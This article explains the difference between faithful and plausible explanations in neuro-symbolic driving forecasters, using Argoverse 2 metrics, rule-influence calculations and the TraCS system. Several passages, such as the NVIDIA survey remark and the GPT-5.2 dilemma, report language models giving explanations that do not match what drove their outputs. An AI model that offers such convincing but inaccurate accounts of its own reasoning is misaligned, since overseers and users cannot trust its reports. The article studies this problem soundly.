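# Faithful and Plausible Explanations in Neuro-Symbolic Driving Models

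## How driving models forecast motion and where rules enter

A neuro-symbolic driving model combines neural networks, which learn patterns from recorded traffic, with explicit symbols and rules that a person can read, such as "cars yield to pedestrians at crosswalks". Engineers build these models to forecast where other road users will go and to plan where the car itself should go. In both cases, the output is a trajectory, a series of positions over the next few seconds. The rule is often also used to explain why the model produced that trajectory. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the computation that produced the output. A rule can be a plausible explanation without being a faithful one, and how large this gap can be depends on where the rule is in the model.

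### What a forecaster receives and returns

A forecasting model predicts the future paths of the road users around a vehicle. Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2025), in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*, state the task in general form. At time $t$, the model receives a road user's trajectory over a past window $[t-\Delta\tau,\ t]$ and contextual information $\mathcal{I}(t)$, and it returns a trajectory over a future window $[t,\ t+\Delta T]$. They write that the contextual information "can be anything relevant to the problem".

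Argoverse 2, a public collection of driving recordings from six US cities, includes a benchmark for motion forecasting. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes its 250,000 scenarios, each 11 seconds long with ten samples a second. The forecaster receives the first 5 seconds, or 50 samples, and has to predict the other 6 for one chosen road user, so each predicted path has 60 points. A scenario contains 73 tracks on average, one for each object that the recording car observed. According to the Argoverse documentation, each track gives the object's position, heading and velocity at each moment, plus its type, such as bus or cyclist. Each scenario also has a map that marks lane boundaries, crosswalks, intersections and the drivable area. The format contains no camera images, since other software has already turned them into tracks.

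Forecasters are trained on recordings that contain the path each road user went on to take, so nobody has to label the right answer by hand. Because the recordings don't include the reason for that path, a forecaster can learn that cars slow down in certain situations, but the data don't determine whether it learns this from the pedestrian, from the crosswalk on the map or from the car already braking.

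Forecasters usually return several candidate trajectories, each with a probability; Argoverse 2 accepts up to six. A car nearing a junction may turn or go straight, and its past five seconds may not settle which, while a single path averaged between the two could run over the kerb. Wilson and colleagues measured how much the extra candidates help. They tested WIMP, a forecaster whose network takes account of interactions between road users, on cars, buses and motorcycles. The endpoint of its top candidate lay 7.71 metres from the truth on average, while the best of its six lay 2.90 metres away. (They had deliberately selected recordings with unusual or crowded motion, so these are not the errors of an ordinary drive.)

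In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is waiting, and a network returns three candidate forecasts: the car yields (probability 0.30), proceeds (0.50) or swerves (0.20).

### How benchmarks score a forecast

The two basic scores are distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and the actual position over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

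$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{x}_t-x_t\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert \hat{x}_T-x_T\rVert .$$

If a prediction is off by 1, 2 and 6 metres at three successive moments, its ADE is 3 metres and its FDE is 6 metres.

With several candidates, the benchmark uses the smallest error among the $K$ most probable ones, giving minADE and minFDE. Suppose the car in the example yielded, the "yield" candidate ends 1.5 metres from where it stopped, and the most probable candidate, "proceed", ends 25 metres past that point. The minFDE is then 1.5 metres with $K=3$ and 25 metres with $K=1$.

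The $K=3$ figure looks excellent, although the network gave the right candidate less than a third of the probability. Brier-style scores, named after an older measure for probability forecasts, penalise this. According to *Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024), the official Argoverse 2 ranking uses brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-c)^2$ to the minFDE, where $c$ is the probability of the best candidate. In the crosswalk case that gives $1.5+(1-0.30)^2=1.99$. If the network had put 0.70 on "yield", the same three trajectories would have scored $1.5+0.09=1.59$. The same penalty can be added to ADE, so a best candidate with an ADE of 0.8 metres and a probability of 0.30 scores $0.8+0.49=1.29$. The sum mixes a distance in metres with a pure number, and even the worst possible misplacement of probability raises the score by no more than one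 extra metre of error would.

Many rule-based methods leave the candidates unchanged and only shift probability among them. If every candidate stays in the comparison, this shift cannot change plain minADE or minFDE. It affects only the Brier-style scores and the scores for $K=1$.

Forecasters also had plenty of room to improve how they assigned probability to candidate paths. On the Argoverse 2 leaderboard of December 2022, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, the leading entry placed at least one of its six endpoints within 2 metres of the truth in 81 per cent of cases. Its minFDE was 1.36 metres and its brier-minFDE was 1.92, so the average penalty for misplaced probability was 0.56. A forecaster that spread its probability evenly over six candidates would incur a penalty of $(5/6)^2\approx 0.69$, so the leading entry was only moderately better than an even spread at picking out its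 own best candidate. The figures are old, but they help explain the appeal of rules, because they suggest that models often propose a good path but assign it too little probability.

The scores in this family do not depend on the reason for a forecast. Two forecasters that return the same candidates with the same probabilities get the same scores, even if one used a traffic rule to compute the probabilities and the other only prints the rule next to them.

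### Forecasting other road users and planning the car's own path

In *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning*, Manas and Paschke (2025) make the usual distinction between prediction, which concerns the other traffic agents, and planning, which has to produce a feasible path for the controlled car that satisfies safety, legal and comfort constraints. In a conventional system, the forecasts are a main input to the planner. For example, if the vehicle ahead is forecast to stop at the crosswalk, the controlled car will start to brake.

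ADE and FDE are used to score planned paths as well as forecasts, so readers can't tell from an ADE alone which kind of model produced it. Autoware Foundation's *Displacement-Based Metrics*, a documentation page for open-source driving software, applies both metrics to a planned trajectory, over its full length and over horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds.

A traffic rule also means something different in a planner than in a forecaster. "Cars yield to pedestrians at crosswalks" is an instruction for a planner, which should break it only when a stronger constraint applies. For a forecaster, the rule is a claim about how other people behave, and some of them do not yield. A forecaster is therefore correct when it predicts "proceed" for a driver who then speeds past the pedestrian.

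An explanation of a forecast can be a claim about the driver or about the model. "The car will yield because a pedestrian is waiting" may give the driver's reason for yielding, or it may mean that the pedestrian's presence raised the model's probability of "yield". The first claim can be true and the second false, for instance when the network relied entirely on the car's falling speed. Only the claim about the model bears on faithfulness. For a planner, the two claims are much closer because the model is driving the car.

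A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a newer kind of planner that takes camera images and produces both text and a trajectory or control commands. It usually builds on a large language model that can also process images. Manas and Paschke cite two early relatives. DriveGPT4 generates driving decisions and plain-language explanations from sensor data, and Waymo's EMMA draws on Google's Gemini models to turn sensor data into future trajectories. Some systems, such as DriveVLM, generate text in stages, first about what is in the scene, then about what other road users will do, then about what the car should do. A VLA's text may thus include a forecast, though its final output is still the car's own path.

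*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the chip maker NVIDIA, covers 130 methods that place some form of reasoning between observation and action, and finds that methods based on language dominate. People can read the text these methods produce and check it against traffic rules, but the text does not always correspond closely to the action. A rubbish bin in the lane and a stalled car call for different descriptions and the same swerve, and a model can describe a scene correctly and then output a poor trajectory. Tang and colleagues warn that the text may be a rationalisation after the fact when a separate component produces the trajectory.

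Time pressure also favors leaving out written reasoning. One planner, OneVL, packs its reasoning into a handful of internal vectors instead of writing it out. It reportedly took 4.46 seconds, compared with 6.58 for a version with written reasoning, and its planning score was marginally higher, at 88.84 against 88.29. Some developers therefore use written reasons to train a model but leave most of the writing out when it drives.

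### Rules, concepts and four ways to attach them

A rule here is a readable statement, in logic or in words, with a condition and a consequence, that someone offers as the reason for a trajectory. A crosswalk on the map is not a rule by itself. Manas and Paschke apply the same test in their survey, which excludes a network that used road boundaries as an input but had no explicit traffic rules.

The condition of a rule refers to concepts: named facts such as "pedestrian present", whose values come from a network or from a geometric calculation. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, show what this looks like in working code. Their system, TraCS, reweights the candidates of an existing forecaster by how well each one complies with a set of traffic rules, and a language model translates those rules from English into logic. Its instructions include the sentence "One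 should be slow at crosswalks" as a worked example. An if-then statement is true whenever its condition fails or its consequence holds, so the translation is

$$\neg\,\text{intersects(crossing)}\ \lor\ \text{speed}<5 .$$

A trajectory complies if it stays off the crossing or its speed is below 5 km/h. The other available concepts include the distance to the nearest pedestrian and whether that distance is shrinking. A program can calculate both from the tracks and the map.

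The translation is readable, but its meaning differs slightly from that of the English sentence. It replaces "slow" with a specific number, so a car that creeps across at 4 km/h in front of a pedestrian complies, and the formula would be a poor substitute for a duty to yield. The vocabulary also lacks terms for some of what a driver would consider. A second language model, which checks the translations, is instructed to accept a reasonable approximation for things the system cannot observe directly, such as turn signals and pedestrians' intentions. For example, "a pedestrian waits to cross" might become "a pedestrian stands within 2 metres of the crosswalk", which is also true of someone waiting there for a bus.

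Other models get their concepts from the network itself. Kohaut and colleagues describe one such forecaster, NeSyMoF, which derives symbolic rules from its network's learned numerical encodings of road users and their surroundings. In these models, a concept's name is a label for something the network has learned, and a separate check is needed to show that the label fits.

Rules can also come after the model is built. Okanovic and colleagues cite the standard ISO 24028, which distinguishes explanations that arise before, during and after modelling. A rule produced after modelling can describe how a forecasting model behaves without being part of it.

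The table sets out four ways to attach a rule to a trajectory, with what each would look like at the crosswalk.

| How the rule attaches | What happens | At the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| It takes part in the computation | A program scores each candidate against the rule, and the scores change the probabilities | The rule lifts "yield" above 0.30 |
| It reasons over learned concepts | A network estimates the facts, and the rule draws a conclusion from them | The network puts "pedestrian waiting" at 0.9, and the rule infers "yield" |
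| Someone fits it after training | An analyst looks for a rule whose results match the outputs of a finished model | The rule agrees with most of the model's earlier "yield" forecasts |
| It comes out as text | A language component generates a sentence before or beside the trajectory | "Yielding to the pedestrian" appears next to a path that brakes |

The rows can overlap. A rule that takes part in the computation may well rely on learned concepts, in which case either the rule or the concepts can be wrong.

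The rows leave out the common practice of writing symbolic constraints into the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Manas and Paschke list hybrid methods that do this. The finished network may then forecast yielding more often because training penalised the alternative, but no rule runs when it makes a forecast. Anyone who cites the rule as the reason for a particular trajectory therefore has to show by a test that the network follows the rule in that scene, much as the analyst who fitted a rule afterwards does.

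In the crosswalk case, a user sees a forecast beside the explanation "cars yield to pedestrians at crosswalks". The network alone favoured "proceed", at 0.50, over "yield", at 0.30. If the final forecast still favours "proceed", the rule cannot be the reason, however sensible it sounds. If the final forecast favours "yield", the rule may have caused the change, but only if it could affect the calculation. Even then, the original 0.30 needs its own explanation, which may not involve the rule, since a car that has been slowing for two seconds is likely to stop whether or not a pedestrian is at the kerb.

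## What separates a faithful explanation from a plausible one

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Much later work has adopted these definitions. One of the paper's examples is a language-processing system with a separate component that writes its explanations. Developers train this component on human-written explanations, so it gets better at writing similar ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the system's prediction.

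Human ratings of an explanation measure its plausibility, even when the raters are asked about faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it leaves information out and will fail to match the computation on some inputs. A determined critic can usually find one. If a single counterexample makes a method unfaithful, practically every method fails, and the label doesn't help anyone choose between them. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, or by region of the input space, down to a single input. Grading by region suits traffic rules. "Cars yield to pedestrians at crosswalks" might account for most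 of a forecast when a car approaches at 40 km/h, but almost none of it when the car is crawling in a queue and the network would forecast a stop anyway.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, reject plausibility as a second goal alongside faithfulness. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade, and persuasion serves the person who gives the explanation. Someone who asks for a model's reasons wants to understand the decision, and may conclude that it was wrong. Building a model to be convincing makes this harder, most of all when its output is mistaken, because the user then receives a good argument for a bad forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie. In their view, the explanation should let users follow the steps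 and decide for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, are more willing to accept plausible but unfaithful explanations for some uses. A student who asks a language model for the value of 5! is helped more by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than by being told that the model had memorised the answer. Similarly, the traffic rule is the right answer for a learner driver who asks why cars stop at crosswalks, because she is asking about traffic rather than about a forecasting model.

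### Four crosswalk cases

Faithfulness and plausibility can vary independently. In the invented cases below, a forecasting model gives "yield" the highest probability for a car nearing a crosswalk. Each cell lists the reason displayed and what the model actually did.

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "A pedestrian is waiting." Without the pedestrian, the model would have favoured "proceed". | "The scene contains more than 90 tracked objects." The model learned that cars go slowly in crowded recordings, and with 60 objects it would have favoured "proceed". |
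| Not faithful | "A pedestrian is waiting." The model relied on the car's falling speed and would have made the same forecast with an empty kerb. | "The car is heading north." The model makes no use of compass direction. |

Both plausible cells contain the same sentence, so readers can't use it to tell the two cases apart. The rule about 90 objects sounds absurd, but an engineer would probably learn the most from it, because it shows that the forecaster may make bad predictions about a lone pedestrian on an empty street. Few people would believe the remark about heading north, so it is unlikely to do much harm.

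Agarwal and colleagues give a medical example of the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation attributes the prediction to the white blood cell count, when it really depends on the number of days since the last appointment. A doctor who knew the true reason would discard the prediction, but the false one reassures her. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending, where a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

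### Correct forecasts, compliant paths and true rules

A correct forecast does not show that the model used the reason given with it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct answers in tests of faithfulness at all, since it should be possible to explain a model's errors as accurately as its successes. If a model forecasts that a car will yield and the car instead speeds past a waiting pedestrian, the forecast was wrong, but "the model expected the car to yield because a pedestrian was waiting" can still be an accurate explanation.

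The same confusion can affect user studies. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the answer. A driving display that showed a tidy traffic rule when the forecaster was right and gibberish when it was wrong would help a safety driver in the same way.

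Compliance depends only on the trajectory, so it does not show whether a rule influenced the model's prediction. Under the formula quoted earlier from TraCS, the system that reweights candidates by traffic rules, a trajectory complies if it stays off the crossing or keeps below 5 km/h. A car that parks 50 metres short of the crosswalk complies, as does one stuck in a traffic jam, and both would still comply if the rule were deleted from the model. A rule can also influence the prediction without making it compliant. If it raises the probability of "yield" from 0.10 to 0.30 but "proceed" remains more likely, the most probable trajectory still breaks the rule.

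Whether a rule is true of human drivers doesn't determine whether it faithfully explains a model's forecast. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the task. True rules are the easiest to credit wrongly, because the better a rule describes drivers, the more often it will agree with any competent forecaster, including one that never used it.

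### Three claims in one "because"

The statement "The model predicted this because of the rule" combines three claims: the rule's concepts represent what their names describe, the rule changes the output, and no unstated factor accounts for most of the prediction. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

An explanation can record a computation exactly and still use misleading names for the concepts in it. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss neural module networks, which answer a question by assembling a chain of small named networks. The chain shows precisely which networks ran, but other researchers called it unfaithful when a network did something other than what its name suggested. Similarly, a forecaster's "pedestrian waiting" concept could respond to the crosswalk's position on the map rather than to a pedestrian. The rule using that concept would still run exactly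 as written, and the forecasts might be good. Researchers call this mismatch between a concept's name and what it responds to a reasoning shortcut when the model still predicts well.

A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg tested text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. The prediction could still depend on the positions of the selected words as well as their meaning. To test how much the positions reveal, they trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On film reviews, it recovered one model's decisions 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing, but only 54 per cent of the time for a model called FRESH, whose two components train separately. They note that this doesn't prove that the predicting component used the positions, only that nothing in the design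 prevents it. Similarly, a driving network could encode something about the car's speed in the exact value of a concept score, such as 0.9 for "pedestrian waiting".

For the claim that the rule changes the output, the quantity to measure is rule influence. It is the total variation distance between the forecast with the rule and the forecast with the rule switched off, all else held fixed. If candidate $k$ has probability $p_k$ with the rule and $q_k$ without it, then

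$$\text{rule influence}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert p_k-q_k\rvert .$$

The sum is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice, once for the candidate that gains it and once for the candidate that loses it. The result is the amount of probability that the rule moves, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a completely different forecast).

In the earlier example, the network assigned 0.30 to "yield", 0.50 to "proceed" and 0.20 to "swerve". If the rule multiplies the weight of "yield" by 3.5 and the program then rescales the three numbers to sum to one, the new forecast is 0.60, 0.29 and 0.11. The differences are 0.30, 0.21 and 0.09, and half their sum is 0.30. Because of the rule, "yield" replaces "proceed" as the most likely outcome.

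A rule's influence depends on the scene. If the network already gave "yield" a probability of 0.80, the same factor of 3.5 would raise it to 0.93, an influence of only 0.13. Rule influence also doesn't show which way the probability moved or whether the leading candidate changed, so it is best read alongside the forecasts with and without the rule. It assumes that the candidates stay the same. When a rule reshapes the trajectories themselves, the comparison has to be between outcomes, for example by counting every path that stops before the crossing as "yield". If a rule was only part of the training loss, it can't be switched off when the model makes a forecast. Retraining the network without the rule would show how it affected training, but not what produced this forecast.

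The remaining claim is that no unstated factor did most of the work. In the scene where the network starts at 0.80, that figure may come almost entirely from the car's braking. The rule then adds 0.13 to a forecast that already favoured yielding. It would be accurate to say that the rule contributed, but "because of the rule" gives it credit for a result that the braking had already produced. (An influence near zero needs care as well, because two causes that are each sufficient alone can hide each other.)

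An explanation can leave things out and still be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reports recent work in which a model that doesn't mention an influential cue may only be giving an incomplete account. Every one-line traffic rule is incomplete in this sense, but it becomes misleading when it omits a factor that mattered more than the one it names.

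Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a case in which the unstated factor is harder to catch. A film reviewer finds a movie about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selecting component classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", which it has learned to associate with bad reviews, but passes on only the word "disappointed". The predicting component then bases its answer on "disappointed", although "Iran" had already determined the result. The driving equivalent would be a forecaster with a gate, a learned component that sets how much a rule counts in a given scene. Suppose the gate lets the yield rule count only when the car is already braking. The pedestrian concept could be accurate and the rule's influence large, but the braking would still have determined the forecast.

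Building rules into a model does not establish any of the three claims. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the weights a network gives to different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later tests cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### When predicting the output is enough

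An engineer might find this too strict. If the rule "yield when a pedestrian is waiting" always matches the forecaster's output, it seems to be a sufficient explanation.

There is good evidence that prediction is at least a useful test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model behaves on related inputs. They put two-way questions to 18 language models, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected the answers with the models' explanations. Other models then guessed the answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the improvement that was possible:

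$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}} .$$

If the guesses are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain information specific to the model that wrote them. However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation for staying on course was a principle against taking active measures, but it swerved when the pedestrians' genders were swapped.

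*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or a language model judge makes the predictions. It uses the measure mainly to test whether explanations are useful, which seems the safer interpretation.

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a car will yield exactly when the car is braking, and a proposed explanation says it predicts yielding when a pedestrian is waiting. In 970 of 1,000 crosswalk recordings, a pedestrian is waiting and the car is braking, or neither is true. The pedestrian rule therefore matches the forecaster in 97 per cent of the recordings, a figure that researchers call fidelity, and is wrong about the other 30. Those 30 include the driver who hasn't noticed the pedestrian, which is the scene where a safety engineer would most want the explanation to be right. Even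 if the rule matched the forecaster in every recording, the two could still disagree in a new scene where a pedestrian is waiting but the car isn't braking, or the reverse. Concluding that they reason the same way because their outputs match requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it as something the field relies on, without endorsing it.

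If the rule also matched the output in every edited scene, with pedestrians added and removed and the car's speed varied, the forecast would depend on the pedestrian just as the rule describes. The rule would then be sufficient for anticipating behaviour, and the objection holds. It also holds in a weaker form for a rule checked only on ordinary traffic, as long as users apply it only there.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is mostly unhelpful for finding faults. When a forecast goes wrong, a developer has to know which part to repair. If the explanation attributes the forecast to the pedestrian but the network used the car's speed, she will inspect the pedestrian detector, find nothing wrong with it, and leave the real error in place. A rule that matches the network's outputs in every edited scene at least helps her find the right input, but it doesn't identify the component that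 went wrong.

Assigning responsibility also requires a faithful explanation, as consumer credit shows. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they reject. Under the official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons given must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose model had relied on a protected characteristic could look for a harmless factor that predicted the same refusals, and a notice naming that factor would defeat the purpose of the law. These rules don't apply to road vehicles, but a similar question arises after a collision. Whether the fault lies with the supplier of the pedestrian detector or the team that trained the network on speeds depends on what the forecast actually used, and a rule that only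 matches the outputs can't establish that.

### Why there is no agreed measure

A model's decision process is not directly observable, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy. Sun's thesis calls the validation of these proxies an open problem. Two common ones show how easily they conflict. Sufficiency asks how much of the model's score survives when it receives only the factors that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness asks how much of the score disappears when it receives everything except those factors. With $s(x)$ as the score for the full input, $x^{R}$ as the named factors alone and $x^{\setminus R}$ as the input without them,

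$$\text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

A faithful explanation should have low SUFF and high COMP, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One example is an invented crosswalk scene in which a pedestrian is waiting and a car is braking behind a stopped vehicle.

| What the forecaster receives | Probability of "yield" |
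|---|---|
| All three facts | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.60 |
| Braking only | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian and stopped vehicle | 0.65 |
| Braking and stopped vehicle | 0.85 |

The explanation "because of the pedestrian" has a SUFF of 0.30, and "because of the braking" has 0.50. Lower is better, so the pedestrian explanation does better on sufficiency. The braking explanation does better on comprehensiveness, because removing the braking lowers the model's score by 0.25, while removing the pedestrian lowers it by 0.05.

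According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither measure is mistaken, because "faithful" only requires an explanation to be accurate about the model and doesn't specify what the explanation should claim. "Because of the pedestrian" may mean that the pedestrian was enough to produce the forecast or that the forecast would have changed without the pedestrian. Which meaning to use has to depend on the explanation's purpose. Rule influence measures how much the forecast changes when a rule is removed, and a rule can score highly on it without being able to produce the forecast alone.

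Even when an explanation has a clear purpose, that purpose may not settle which measure to use. In their credit example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. This division avoids counting the joint effect twice, but it leaves out the most helpful corrections, since correcting either interacting factor would have lowered the score by 4.

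Measures of faithfulness still disagree when developers train models to be more faithful. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models towards one measure at a time and checked whether the others improved. Four of their measures alter the model's written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and record how far the probability of the original answer falls, much as rule influence records a shift in a forecast. Training on one of these four improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one set of questions and in 51 of 72 on a second set. Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the tests, since a faithful model's answer should stay the same in one of the four, which rewords the reasoning, but change in the other three.

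However, the measures have something in common. Sun and colleagues also trained models on a different kind of test, which makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. This training improved scores on text-based tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on the first set of questions and 23 of 25 on the second.

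## Rules built into the computation of a trajectory

When a system uses a rule to compute a forecast, a developer can switch the rule off, rerun the calculation and see what changes. This is unusually easy with TraCS, a system by Kohaut and colleagues that uses traffic rules to reweight a forecasting network's candidate trajectories, because the six candidates stay the same and the network needs no retraining. Even so, a TraCS forecast may agree with a rule that had no effect on it.

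### From a regulation to a score

The language model that translates an English traffic rule into a logic program may need several attempts. If the second model rejects the program's meaning or a compiler rejects its syntax, the translating model receives the criticism and tries again. Kohaut and colleagues tested this on seven rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed all seven at the first attempt, while the smaller Qwen3 27B passed two at the first attempt and six after revisions.

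Under the rules, pedestrians should move no faster than 5 km/h and should be on the road only within 5 metres of a crossing. Buses must use a bus lane if there is one within 5 metres, except at intersections, and cars should stay more than 5 metres from other vehicles. None of the seven rules requires a car to yield to a pedestrian, so if a display had printed "yields to the pedestrian" beside a forecast from this experiment, the explanation would have been false. The crosswalk examples below assume that someone has added such a rule.

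The program then estimates, for each point on each candidate trajectory, the probability that the road user complies with the rules. The facts are uncertain because maps are imprecise, so TraCS shifts the map's features at random many times and estimates from the results how likely it is that a point lies on the road, for example. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts, $\mathcal{J}$, under which the rules hold:

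$$P(\text{compliant})=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{J}}\ \prod_{a} P\big(a=j(a)\big).$$

Here $a$ is a single fact and $j(a)$ is its value, true or false, in combination $j$. Suppose a slow-moving pedestrian has a 0.6 probability of being on the road and a 0.3 probability of being within 5 metres of a crossing. Three combinations comply: off the road and near the crossing (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), off the road and far from it (0.28), and on the road but near it (0.18). Their probabilities add up to 0.58, and the remaining 0.42 is the probability that the pedestrian is on the road and far from a crossing. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the facts are independent.

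TraCS scores a trajectory by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of compliance at its points. A single very low value lowers this mean more than it would lower an ordinary average. If nine points score 0.9 and one scores 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.57 and the ordinary mean is 0.81. Kohaut and colleagues chose the geometric mean to reflect that even isolated violations are unacceptable under the law. But over the 60 points of an Argoverse trajectory, one point at 0.01 lowers a score of 0.90 only to about 0.83, so a brief violation lowers the score only slightly unless its probability of compliance is practically zero.

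Finally, TraCS rescales the candidates' scores to sum to one, which discards the absolute level of compliance. Scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 are the same after rescaling as scores of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. In the second case, the first candidate gets a rescaled score of 0.70 even though it almost certainly breaks the rule. A rescaled score of 0.70 therefore means only that a trajectory complies much better than the alternatives, and a display that presented it as "this path obeys the rule" could be wrong.

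### Combining the rule with the network

TraCS then combines the network's probability for candidate $k$ with the rule score:

$$p_k^{\text{fused}}\propto\exp\!\Big(\log p_k^{\text{neural}}+w\,\big(\log p_k^{\text{symbolic}}-\log\tfrac{1}{6}\big)\Big).$$

The weight $w$ comes from the gate and is either 0 or 1. Kohaut and colleagues subtract $\log\frac{1}{6}$, the value for a rule that favours none of the six candidates, so that an uninformative rule adds nothing. In fact, the subtraction never affects the forecast. It multiplies all six weights by the same number, $6^{w}$, and that number cancels when the program rescales the results to sum to one. The formula reduces to

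$$p_k^{\text{fused}}\propto p_k^{\text{neural}}\times\big(p_k^{\text{symbolic}}\big)^{w}.$$

With the gate open, TraCS multiplies the two probabilities and rescales. With the gate closed, the network's forecast passes through unchanged.

The gate is itself a small neural network, with about 50,000 parameters. To train it, Kohaut and colleagues took recordings in which the true path was known and searched, in each one, for the weight between 0 and 1 that minimised the expected error of the combined forecast:

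$$w^{*}=\arg\min_{w\in[0,1]}\ \sum_{k=1}^{6}p_k^{\text{fused}}(w)\cdot\text{ADE}_k .$$

The best weight was usually close to 0 or 1, which is one reason the gate is a switch. It opens when the gate network's output reaches a threshold set separately for each forecaster.

In use, the true path is not yet known, so the gate estimates whether the rule will help. Its inputs are 43 summary numbers, such as how closely the rule's ranking of the candidates agrees with the network's, plus a few hundred learned features from the forecasting network. It has therefore learned to recognise scenes where the rule tends to improve accuracy, which may differ from the scenes where the rule applies. For example, a vehicle could be legally required to yield to a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk, and the gate could stay closed because the network usually forecasts such scenes well without the rule.

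### Three crosswalk scenes

In the invented scenes below, the rule scores for "yield", "proceed" and "swerve" are always 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, while the network's probabilities and the gate's state vary. Rule influence is the amount of probability that the rule moves, as defined earlier.

| Scene | Network alone | Final forecast | Rule influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network favours "proceed", gate open | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.64, 0.30, 0.06 | 0.34 |
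| Network favours "yield", gate open | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Network favours "yield", gate closed | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0 |

When the network gives "proceed" the highest probability, multiplying the probabilities by the rule scores gives 0.21, 0.10 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 0.33, produces the final forecast. "Yield" now ranks above "proceed" because of the rule, and switching the rule off would reverse their order.

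TraCS also makes it possible to calculate exactly how much each part contributed. The network's odds of "yield" against "proceed" were 0.30 to 0.50, or 0.6. The rule's odds were 0.70 to 0.20, or 3.5. Multiplying the two gives the odds in the final forecast, 2.1. Where the network already favoured yielding, its odds were 5.3 and the rule again contributed a factor of 3.5. There the rule made the forecast more confident, but the network contributed more and would have ranked "yield" first on its own.

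With the gate closed, the rule contributed nothing, but a display that printed "yields to the pedestrian" next to the most probable trajectory would show the same sentence in all three scenes. TraCS calculates the rule scores before the gate acts, because the gate uses them as inputs. An engineer who checked the system's records would therefore find a score of 0.70 for "yield" and could wrongly conclude that the rule had selected the trajectory.

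According to Kohaut and colleagues, the gate is also closed in most test scenes. Citing the relevant traffic rule as the reason for every forecast would therefore be wrong most of the time, even though the system evaluates the rule in every scene.

### The shuffle test and what it can establish

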